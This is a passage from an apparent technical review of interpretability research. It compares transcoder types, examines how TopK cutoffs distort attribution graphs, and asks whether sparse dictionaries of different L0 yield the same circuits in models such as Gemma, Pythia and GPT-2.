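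The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer transcoder. Its graph did include a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both received most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identified particular words or were active almost everywhere.

The two graphs therefore support different accounts of the same prediction. In the per-layer graph, the model uses general knowledge of grammar even in a memorised text. One path responds to the "and/or" construction and the context of software licences and leads to "sell", while the verb list determines the form of the word. A few direct connections from words specific to the MIT licence may add a memorised correction. In the cross-layer graph, the model looks up the whole passage and doesn't use general grammar. The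 two accounts lead to different predictions about how Gemma would continue a slightly altered licence.

The steering results are fairly convincing evidence that Gemma has a general representation of verb form and uses it here. They are weaker evidence about how the model builds that representation, because steering changes the features themselves and not the steps that produce them. Although there is no matching feature, several early features could still together write along the same direction at layers 22 and 25, where the verb features are. Adding up what the cross-layer features write at those layers would help answer this.

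Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a lookup table, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be showing intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't perform. Per-layer transcoders aren't a reliable standard, since neither type of transcoder did clearly better in the disturbance tests described earlier. Olah's result also applies to both types. If copies of the licence were common in the training data of either transcoder, the comma feature or the direct connections from licence-specific words could reflect memorisation by the transcoder rather than by Gemma.

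### Is the cause the transcoder or the sparsity?

Only the experiments on the two constructed models vary the sparsity penalty. The GPT-2 comparison keeps L0 roughly equal and changes the type of transcoder. The Gemma comparisons use dictionaries from different projects, so width, L0 and training can differ along with the type. None of these experiments shows that a Gemma or GPT-2 circuit loses steps as its dictionary becomes sparser.

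The objective does suggest how the two causes interact. When a strict limit removes the feature for an intermediate step from a per-layer transcoder, features in other layers can't write to that layer's output, so most of what is missing should end up in an error node, where a reader can see it. In a cross-layer transcoder, features in earlier layers can supply the missing output, and the graph then looks complete. Raising L0 should make this less likely, because dropping a feature then improves the objective less. But raising L0 doesn't favor learning the step, since a shortcut that reconstructs every layer perfectly has the same error as the real circuit.

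To test this directly, researchers could train cross-layer transcoders of the same width at several L0 levels and measure how much of each answer comes from features in the first two layers. If sparsity causes the shortcuts, that share should rise as L0 falls. They would still have to cut the connections between layers in the model itself to find out whether it performs the missing steps.

### Changing the penalty

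Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's writing vectors layer by layer instead of taking their joint length. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues already used summed lengths in 2024, partly because the joint length would have rewarded spreading features across layers. They also noted that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and total L0. A trainer who compares dictionaries only on that trade-off would therefore tend to choose the joint length, which penalizes shortcuts less.

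Jakob Hansen tried summed lengths while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The lengths of the writing vectors varied more, which made it harder to choose the setting inside the hyperbolic tangent. This is one informal trial, but the earlier table suggests why the change might do so little. A strongly active feature already receives nearly the maximum penalty, so a larger number inside the hyperbolic tangent hardly increases it. For a feature that writes to four layers, switching to summed lengths raises the penalty only from 0.96 to 1.00. Applying the hyperbolic tangent to each layer separately and adding the results would raise it to 3.05, the same as for four separate features. That would be a stronger test of the proposal, although it would also penalise features that really do persist.

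Another option is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. It would prevent the longest jumps but still allow shortcuts within five layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tried similar limits on a related kind of dictionary and found that performance changed steadily as the limit increased, with no obvious best value. Lange and colleagues also consider penalising large differences in L0 between layers, but this could force a transcoder to learn unnecessary features for a layer that does very little.

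Olah instead penalises the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, so that the two respond similarly to small changes in their input. In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorising feature and left the others slightly distorted. A perfect match may not be desirable in a language model, where superposition would add small responses unrelated to the features in use. Nobody seems to have tried the method on skipped steps, but the XOR model would be a good first test. When the answer is true, the real second layer responds to changes in *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, while a transcoder with no active second-layer features doesn't respond at all. The penalty would therefore discourage the shortcut.

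## What happens to a circuit when an intervention changes which features are active?

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include only features that are active on the original prompt. An intervention, such as switching off one feature, can change which features are active in later layers. With TopK dictionaries, such changes are common and can be large. The graph has no node for a feature that becomes active only after the intervention.

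### A small push across the cutoff

Under TopK, only the $k$ features with the highest scores (pre-activations) are active. Suppose $k = 2$ and features A to E have scores of 5.0, 3.0, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.4. If switching off a feature in the previous layer lowers A's score by 0.2 and raises C's by 0.2, C becomes active and B becomes inactive, even though B's score has not changed.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after |
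|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

C's score overtakes B's, so C's activation rises from 0 to 3.1 and B's falls from 3.0 to 0, although B's score hasn't changed. The vector of scores moves about 0.28, while the vector of activations moves about 4.3, roughly 15 times as far.

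With ReLU, all five features would be active before and after, and the activations would move by only 0.28. A ReLU feature can still switch on or off, but its activation changes continuously when it does. A JumpReLU feature's activation jumps between zero and the feature's own threshold, which is why *AbsTopK* (2025) groups JumpReLU with hard thresholding and ReLU with soft thresholding. But each JumpReLU feature depends only on its own score, so C couldn't make B inactive.

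Smoothing the cutoff during training doesn't necessarily remove the jumps. *SoftSAE* trains with a smooth version of TopK but returns to exact TopK after training. Random noise can also disrupt a hard selection. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added before the selection step scrambled which features TopK and BatchTopK selected, and reconstruction worsened with the scrambling.

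### Selecting the features again

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li measured how often such changes happen and whether a graph can predict them. The study defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature switches on or off. If $p_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$ are the $k$-th highest score and the next one down, the margin is

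$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is active},\\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is inactive}.\end{cases}$$

The zeros appear because TopK dictionaries of this kind never activate a feature with a negative score. In the example, A has a margin of 2.1, B of 0.1 and C of −0.1, so a rise of 0.2 is enough to activate C.

Li's graphs connect an SAE at one layer to an SAE at the next. Each edge weight is the derivative of a later feature's score with respect to an earlier feature's activation, taken through the whole transformer block between them. Multiplying the weights by the change in the earlier activation gives a predicted change in every later score, $\widehat{\Delta p}$. The standard graph and Li's "margin graph" turn those changes into activations differently:

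$$\hat z_{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p}).$$

Here $z$ holds the activations before the intervention, and $P$ discards the predicted change for every feature that was inactive. In the example, the standard graph correctly lowers A to 4.8 but leaves B at 3.0 and C at 0. The margin graph applies the TopK rule again to the new scores and gets all five activations right.

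Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the block between the layers is affine along the intervention, meaning that the block's output changes in proportion to the size of the intervention. The derivative gives the exact change in that output. A feature's score is an affine function of the output, so the predicted scores are exact too, and applying the dictionary's own rule to them gives the exact activations. The margin graph's errors therefore come only from curvature in the block, whereas the standard graph can be badly wrong even when the block has no curvature.

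### How often the active features change

Li tested five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, one public ReLU pair, and eight pairs trained for the study. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li removed each active feature in the first layer, one at a time, and computed the true activations in the next layer. Li measured error as the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes in activation, divided by the length of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1.

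| Dictionary pair | $k$ | Removals that change the active features | Share of change on features switching on or off | Median error, standard graph | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 16 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 16 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 16 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 32 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
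| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 16 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Li's own, Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 32 | 92% | 79% | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | none | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The fourth column gives the share of the squared change in activations, averaged over the removals that changed which features were active. On the TopK pairs, most of the response to removing one feature is other features switching on or off, which the standard graph can't represent.

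The standard graph works well for small interventions. When Li reduced a feature's activation by 10%, the set of active features changed in 19–25% of cases on the public TopK pairs, and the standard graph's median error was at most 0.02. But researchers usually switch features off or push them far beyond their normal range.

Most of the improvement comes from updating the cutoff. Li also tried a version that predicted every score but kept the old cutoff. In the five-feature example, it would add C to the active features without removing B. When Li pooled complete removals with two milder interventions, this version's median error on the first pair in the table was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. Margins alone weren't enough to predict which features would switch on. On the same pair, choosing the inactive features nearest the cutoff was right 43% of the time, compared with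 85% for ranking them by their predicted new scores.

The margin graph's advantage over the standard graph shrinks when several features are removed at once, because a larger change moves the block further from affine behaviour. When Li removed all 16 active features on the first pair, the margin graph was slightly worse, with an error of 0.670 compared with 0.631 for the standard graph. This matters for circuits because researchers often switch off a group of features together. Running the block again after each intervention gives the exact answer. For 48 interventions at one position, this took 2.9 milliseconds on an A100, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

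### TopK against ReLU

Removing a feature from the ReLU pair also switched others on or off in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the change. The standard graph's median error was 0.075, about a tenth of its error on the TopK pair for the same model and layers. This fits the example, in which a ReLU activation changes no more than its score does.

The two pairs also differ in their training and in L0. The ReLU pair had 44,343 removals at 512 positions, or about 87 active features per token in the first layer, compared with 16 for TopK. Removing one feature out of 87 is probably a smaller disturbance than removing one out of 16, which may explain part of the ReLU pair's lower error. The ReLU pair has no jumps at zero because of the ReLU function itself, but one pair isn't enough to determine how much of the remaining difference is due to L0.

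### More accurate features, less accurate outputs

In Li's test, a graph that was better at predicting the later features was worse at predicting the model's output. The test used prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which Pythia-70M should prefer "is" to "are". Li changed one feature at layer 3 and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, as a difference in logits. Li then inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model at layer 4 and ran the rest of the model from there.

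| Activations used at layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

These averages cover 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect on the output. The margin graph's error was almost twice the standard graph's and higher than the error from predicting no effect.

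Li attributes the result to the reconstruction error, which the test kept at its value from before the intervention. The row for the exact activations shows that faulty feature predictions aren't the main problem. In the five-feature example, replacing B with C removes 3.0 units along B's direction and adds 3.1 along C's. If those directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 4.3, although the model's own activation may have moved very little. In the real model, the error changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess movement. When the test holds the error fixed, all of the excess reaches later layers.

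Li's measurements support this account. On the public TopK pairs, the change in the reconstruction from features switching on or off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation. On the ReLU pair, it was 0.045 times as large.

Attribution graphs with transcoders also treat error nodes as constants, so updating the active features while holding the errors fixed could cause the same problem there. The standard graph freezes both the active features and the errors, which worked better in Li's test than freezing only the errors. But Li tested one pair of SAEs on one grammatical task, with changes only at the last token. Li dropped a second task, continuing a repeated sequence, because the model got only 44% of trial prompts right.

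Omitting the change in the SAE's reconstruction error also makes predictions over two steps inaccurate. Li predicted features at layer 5 from an intervention at layer 3, passing the change through the SAE at layer 4. The median prediction error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, and even the exact layer-4 features gave 0.996. Passing the change directly through the residual stream and using a dictionary only at layer 5 reduced it to 0.053. Correct features at each step are therefore not enough to predict effects through several layers if the changes in reconstruction error are left out.

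### Moving a graph to another training run

The cutoff can also make graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Individual features often don't reappear when training starts from another random seed, although *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the unstable ones tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional spaces. Two dictionaries could therefore divide much the same space into different features.

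Li used six training runs with different seeds to test whether one run's graph could be rebuilt from another's. The method writes each feature's reading or writing direction as a combination of up to 32 corresponding directions from the other dictionary. If those combinations are exact, one graph converts exactly into the other, with no need to match features one to one. Li scored each conversion by the share of squared edge weights it reproduced:

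$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert A_t - \hat A_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert A_t \rVert^2},$$

where $A_t$ is the original graph at position $t$ and $\hat A_t$ is the converted one. For complete graphs, including inactive features, combinations scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching only 0.22.

An ordinary attribution graph shows only the part of the original graph between active features. For that part, the score was 0.85 when the other dictionary could use all its features, but 0.47 when it could use only its active ones. The drop was nearly as large, from 0.85 to 0.51, for two runs that started from the same seed but saw the training data in a different order.

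Most of the loss came from features that ranked just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop between seeds, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. But 10% is about 1,600 features, 50 times as many as were active. The missing connections are therefore spread over too many features to read in a graph, and adding back only the few closest to the cutoff might not recover much.

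### Would a different $k$ help?

Li's appendices contain no comparison that changes $k$ alone, because the dictionaries with 16, 25 and 32 active features also differ in model, width or training. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, removing a feature changed the active set in 84% of cases at $k = 16$ and 92% at $k = 32$, but the second dictionary is half as wide and was trained on much less data. The study shows that graphs are sensitive to the cutoff, but it does not measure the effect of moving the cutoff.

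A higher $k$ could make jumps smaller but more common. With $k = 4$ in the five-feature example, B and C would both stay active and no feature would jump. The cutoff would also fall from 3.0 to 1.0, so any feature that crossed it would jump by less. But scores may be closer together further down the ranking, in which case more features would cross the cutoff.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found evidence of this crowding by varying $k$ and width separately. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tested whether features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. The table shows averages over three widths. "Rare" features are active 0.5–5% of the time.

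| $k$ | Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff | Rare features that stay active |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 27% | 59.1% |
| 128 | 54% | 49.7% |

Increasing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 had almost no effect on either measure. At $k = 128$, the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. In a public JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, 62% of the features nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those furthest away. Hard thresholds can therefore make features unstable even when the number of active features isn't fixed.

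These results don't show that a higher $k$ makes circuits less stable under intervention. A paraphrase changes the whole input, and some rare features may correctly respond to a particular wording. The group also averaged each text over its tokens for the test, although the SAEs were trained on single tokens. At high $k$, the score at the cutoff is often negative, so a swap there can involve two inactive features. The small gaps may therefore make jumps in activation seem more common than they are.

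Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff during training halved the share of texts with a small gap in the widest dictionary at $k = 128$, but reconstruction error rose fourfold and rare features became less stable. Huang and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their close competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty raised that share by less than two percentage points on a Qwen model and didn't raise it on Gemma. The group didn't test whether the penalty makes circuits more reliable.

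## Do dictionaries of different sparsity give the same circuit for the same behaviour?

Nobody seems to have tested this by changing only L0 while keeping the model, prompts, dictionary type, width, training data and pruning the same. In the closest existing comparison, one recognisable part of the circuit stayed in the same layer when L0 changed, but the measured effects of its features shrank. The other evidence is indirect, and suggests that individual features often differ between dictionaries while the broad steps of the circuit sometimes stay the same.

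Pruning has to stay the same when dictionaries are compared, because it can change a circuit even when the dictionary doesn't change, as Parekh's nine settings showed. It also affects which kinds of features remain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts how many features in attribution graphs closely copy a single MLP neuron. For one Gemma 3 27B transcoder, these made up 22%, 15% or 11% of the early-layer features, depending on the pruning strength.

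### The nearest existing comparisons

The dictionaries for a first test already exist. Gemma Scope includes several SAEs for each part of Gemma 2 2B, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, note that these differ mainly in L0, but they used only the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 for each part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, made the same choice for all 26 layers. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) tried several L0 levels on Gemma 2 2B to simplify task vectors, which are internal vectors that make a model perform a task shown in its prompt, but didn't compare circuits between levels.

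The closest match comes from Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, who studied how language models keep notes about a user across conversations. The Write operation extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, change or delete a stored fact, and Read answers a question from the stored facts. For each operation, the group built 200 attribution graphs and picked out the features that recurred most often. They then switched off the top ten on new examples and measured the average change in the probability of the model's own answer, $\overline{\Delta p}$. To check that these features were special, they repeated the test with random active features from the same layers and took the difference:

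$$\text{causal gap} = \left|\,\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\right|.$$

With the default transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, the gaps were 0.29 for Write, 0.41 for Manage and 0.33 for Read. The top 30 features for Write and the top 30 for Read had 13 features in common, an overlap of 0.277. The two circuits shared a cluster of features in layer 31, called a "hub".

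Mao and colleagues then kept the same model but switched to the less sparse "L0-big" transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, the collection for Gemma 3. The causal gaps and the overlap between Write and Read fell, but the hub stayed in layer 31.

The smaller gaps don't necessarily mean that the new circuits were worse, because a less sparse dictionary may spread the same information over more features, so that removing ten of them does less damage. The number of features removed also mattered in Qwen-3 8B, where the gap for Write rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the group removed 100 features instead of ten, using the same dictionary. The stable hub is an encouraging but very coarse result. It shows where Write and Read meet, but not which steps lead there, and layer 31 is close to the end of a 34-layer model. Without repeated training runs at each L0, we can't tell how much of the difference is ordinary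 variation between dictionaries.

### What counts as the same circuit?

Two graphs can match in some respects but not others. For example, two dictionaries might give these invented graphs for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Step | Features at the higher L0 | Features at the lower L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Dallas" | The same feature |
| Texas | "Texas places", "Texas history" | "Texas" |
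| Capital | "capital" | The same feature |
| Answer | "say Austin" | "say Austin or Houston" |

In both graphs, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the Texas and capital features activate the answer feature. The higher-L0 graph has five edges and the lower-L0 graph has three. No edge appears in both graphs, because each edge has at least one node that the other graph lacks.

| Measure | Result |
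|---|---|
| Features in both graphs | 2 of 7 |
| Edges in both graphs | 0 of 8 |
| Edges in both graphs after grouping features by step | 3 of 3 |
| Pairs of steps in the same order | 4 of 4 |

The graphs would look identical to a researcher who compared their steps, but entirely different to one who counted shared edges. The steps are closer to what most people mean by an explanation, but graphs are less likely to match by chance on stricter measures such as shared edges.

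Two graphs can contain the same steps but differ in how important each step is. Suppose the answer feature has a total input of 2.4 in both graphs. At the higher L0, the two Texas features supply 1.8 of this and the capital feature 0.6. At the lower L0, the Texas feature supplies 1.0, the capital feature 0.6 and an error node 0.8. The first graph predicts that removing Texas would cut the input by 75%, while the second predicts 42%. This comparison is especially useful because researchers can remove Texas in the original model and see which prediction is closer.

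### Matching features and groups

Counting shared features requires a rule for deciding when features from two dictionaries are the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, pair the features one to one so that their writing directions are as similar as possible overall. For two dictionaries with $n$ features each, and writing directions $a_i$ and $b_j$, their score is

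$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions in a different order.

When L0 changes, this score can miss absorption, because it ignores when features are active and absorption leaves the general feature's writing direction unchanged. It also handles splitting poorly, because it allows a general feature only one partner even if three narrow features replace it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* found that graphs from different training runs match much better when a feature can correspond to a combination of others.

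Grouping features by meaning handles splitting better, but the result depends on who does the grouping, because someone who expects a Texas step can usually find a few features to put in it. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) offers a more objective method. It describes each feature by the model's internal states when the feature is active, giving more weight to strong activations. The distance between two features is how far one collection of states must be moved to match the other, and features that are close form a supernode. The method compares features from different layers of a model, but the same idea could be used to compare dictionaries with different L0s.

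The order of steps can also be compared by counting ordered pairs. The example has four: Dallas before Texas, Dallas before the answer, Texas before the answer, and capital before the answer. If another graph skipped Texas and went straight from Dallas to the answer, it would have only two of these. This measure would detect the kind of missing step that Lange and colleagues worry about in cross-layer transcoders.

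### How much do dictionaries differ at the same L0?

Dictionaries trained with different random seeds disagree even when L0 is the same, so any effect of L0 has to be distinguished from that disagreement. The 30% overlap between seeds mentioned earlier comes from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They measured it for dictionaries with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, but saw the same problem in several layers of three language models.

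As a rough calculation, suppose each feature in a graph has a 30% chance of having a counterpart in the other run's graph. Two graphs with 50 features each would share about 15, for a Jaccard index of 15/85, or 0.18. An edge needs a counterpart at both ends, which has a chance of about 9% if the two ends are independent, so the index for edges would be only about 0.05. The real numbers could be higher, because features that matter in circuits may be more reproducible than the average feature. But an edge index of 0.05 between two L0 levels would not be enough to show that L0 caused the difference, since separate runs could differ that much anyway.

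Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations with different seeds. This conflicts less with the 30% than it seems to, because their score averages the similarity of the best pairs of features, whereas the 30% is a count of shared features. If every feature had a partner with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8, the average would be 0.80, but no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.9.

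The two papers seem to disagree about TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on constructed data, where TopK matched the true features with a score of 0.97 and a standard SAE with 0.63. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) supports Song and colleagues. In DINOv2, a vision model, agreement between seeds at an L0 of about 32 was 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU. The difference may depend on the model, the width or the details of training, so a baseline from one study isn't safe to use in another.

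Width affects how well dictionaries from different runs agree, partly because spare features allow several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs learn different versions. In one of Song and colleagues' constructed models, the dictionary had 160 features for 80 true ones. Each run matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but the runs matched one another at only 0.77. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. Two fairly accurate dictionaries can therefore disagree, and agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they are accurate.

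Song and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, separate TopK runs learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. Both runs must use the same $k$ and reconstruct the data almost perfectly, and each encoder must recover the right activations from any combination of $k$ features. The data must also contain enough different combinations. The theorem doesn't cover two dictionaries with different values of $k$. If the model really uses more than $k$ features at a time, the sparser dictionary usually can't meet the reconstruction condition.

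### Circuits vary even without a dictionary

Circuits for the same behaviour can also differ when no dictionary is used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits among a model's own components, such as attention heads, rather than learned features. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, including "greater than". To imitate fresh samples of prompts, they resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search on each new dataset. The resulting circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.561.

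Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. For "greater than" in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of the method gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The circuits had nearly the same error rate, 19% and 20%, but shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

| What changed | What the number measures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, SAE for Llama 3 8B (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) | Share of features in both runs | 30% |
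| Seed, TopK SAEs for language models (Song and colleagues) | Average similarity of paired features | About 0.80 |
| Resampled prompts (Méloux and colleagues) | Edge overlap | 0.561 |
| Paraphrased prompts (same study) | Edge overlap | 0.799 |
| Search settings (same study) | Lowest edge overlap with a typical circuit | 0.071 |

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each edge exactly and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects with a common shortcut, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, a threshold their own circuits typically did not meet.

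Two circuits for the same behaviour may differ because the model uses different components on different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that this happens when prompts are rephrased. A comparison of L0 levels should therefore use exactly the same prompts for every dictionary, and enough of them to show whether a difference is consistent.

### A language model with known features

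In most language models, nobody can say which of two conflicting dictionaries is right. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model where this is easier to judge. It was trained on simple children's stories and has five layers, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block. Only the eight most active neurons in a block can contribute on any token, so the block's output is always a sum of at most eight known directions. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. When another language model described neurons from examples and used the descriptions to predict their activity, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

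The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders on the middle layer, with 8,192 features to match the true number and $K$ set to 4, 8 or 16. For each true direction, they found the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities. The table shows the averages over three seeds.

| $K$ | Transcoder, reading directions | Transcoder, writing directions | SAE, writing directions | Transcoder error |
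|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 |
| 8 (true value) | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 |

A $K$ of 4 was clearly worse than the true value, which fits the earlier evidence that having too few active features damages the features a dictionary learns. These averages varied by no more than 0.0002 between seeds, too little to explain the difference. But 16 was slightly better than 8 on every measure, unlike in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature model, where too high an L0 also did damage. This may be because the score uses only the closest learned feature for each true one, so it isn't affected by extra features that are wrong and doesn't measure whether features are active at the right times.

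Even with the right $K$ and width, the dictionary did not fully recover the true features, since the similarity for writing directions was only 0.709. The training method also mattered more than whether $K$ was 8 or 16. A Matryoshka transcoder with $K = 8$ scored 0.559.

Korznikov and colleagues also traced circuits, but they used the model's own neurons instead of the learned features, so they didn't test whether the circuits change with $K$. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" about 95% of its original probability with all other neurons switched off. Over 16 prompts, the median was 12 neurons.

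One of these prompts shows why two different circuits can both be right. The model completes "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror". Three neurons alone produce 96% of the original probability, but switching off those three leaves about 90% of it, so the model must have at least one other route to the answer. If a dictionary with $K = 4$ found one route and a dictionary with $K = 16$ found another, the graphs might share nothing, although both would describe something the model can do.

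### Subject and verb in two models

Marks and colleagues compared circuits from quite different dictionaries when they studied how models make a verb agree with its subject. One prompt was "The girl that the teacher sees", which should continue with "has", or with "have" if "girl" is changed to "girls". This is difficult because "teacher" stands between the subject and the verb.

The dictionaries were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B. Each feature's effect was an estimate of how much the model's preference for the right verb would change if that feature took its value from the prompt with the other subject. The circuit consisted of the features whose average effect was above a threshold.

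The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223, but the main steps were the same. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others then promote matching verbs. A second path uses features that detect the beginning and end of the clause "that the teacher sees" to carry this information to the last word. Only the Gemma circuit had features that stay active throughout a singular or plural noun phrase.

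The Pythia and Gemma circuits have the same steps but no features in common. This comparison gives little evidence about sparsity, because the models are different and the L0s were similar, at 54 to 108 for Pythia's residual-stream SAEs and around 100 for Gemma's. The extra noun-phrase features could reflect a real difference between the models or a gap in Pythia's dictionary.

The circuits were also kept small so that people could label every node. Each recovered only about 21% of the model's preference for the right verb, measured against a baseline in which every node's value is replaced by its average. The agreement therefore covers the most prominent steps, and the rest of the two circuits could differ much more.

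Within each model, circuits for a related task shared over 85% of their features with the circuit for this task. In the related task's sentences, a phrase such as "near the cars" separates the subject from the verb. Feature overlap is therefore informative when both circuits use the same dictionary, but low overlap between circuits from different dictionaries could just mean that the dictionaries divide the same information differently.

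### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known test of whether a broad account holds across dictionaries of different sparsity is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path leads directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

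Hanna and colleagues reached the same two-step account for Gemma 2 2B with their circuit-tracer library. They used a different model and per-layer transcoders, so the individual features can't be the same, and the account evidently doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. But the model, dictionary type, width and L0 all changed together, so we don't know whether the Texas step would appear at every L0 within either model.

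Dictionaries of different sparsity might give different circuits for the same behaviour. Dallas is nearly always a sign of Texas, just as "short" always starts with S, so a sparse dictionary could absorb Texas into the "Dallas" feature. The graph would then go straight from Dallas to Austin, even if the model still computed the state first. In the MIT licence example, changing the type of transcoder altered the broad account in a similar way.

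Researchers who replicate the result group features by hand, and may also find a Texas group partly because they know the original result and expect one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces this problem by grouping features automatically and filtering out unstable groups. It then tests the remaining groups with swaps in four subject areas, including one on the USA, and uses random features as controls. Applying such a method to dictionaries with several L0s would show whether a Texas group appears without researchers looking for one.

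Another broad finding has held up across several dictionaries. Anthropic's researchers found that steering Haiku's choice of rhyme in a poem worked at one particular position in the text. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the test with six open cross-layer transcoders for four smaller models. The effect was strongest at the last token of the prompt in six of seven combinations, and one token earlier in the seventh. Two of the dictionaries were for Gemma 2 2B and had about 426,000 and 2.5 million features, so the position seems robust to a large change in width, although L0 may have changed as well. The size of the effect was less consistent, and the paper counts it as behavioural in only two of the seven combinations.

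### An experiment that would settle the matter

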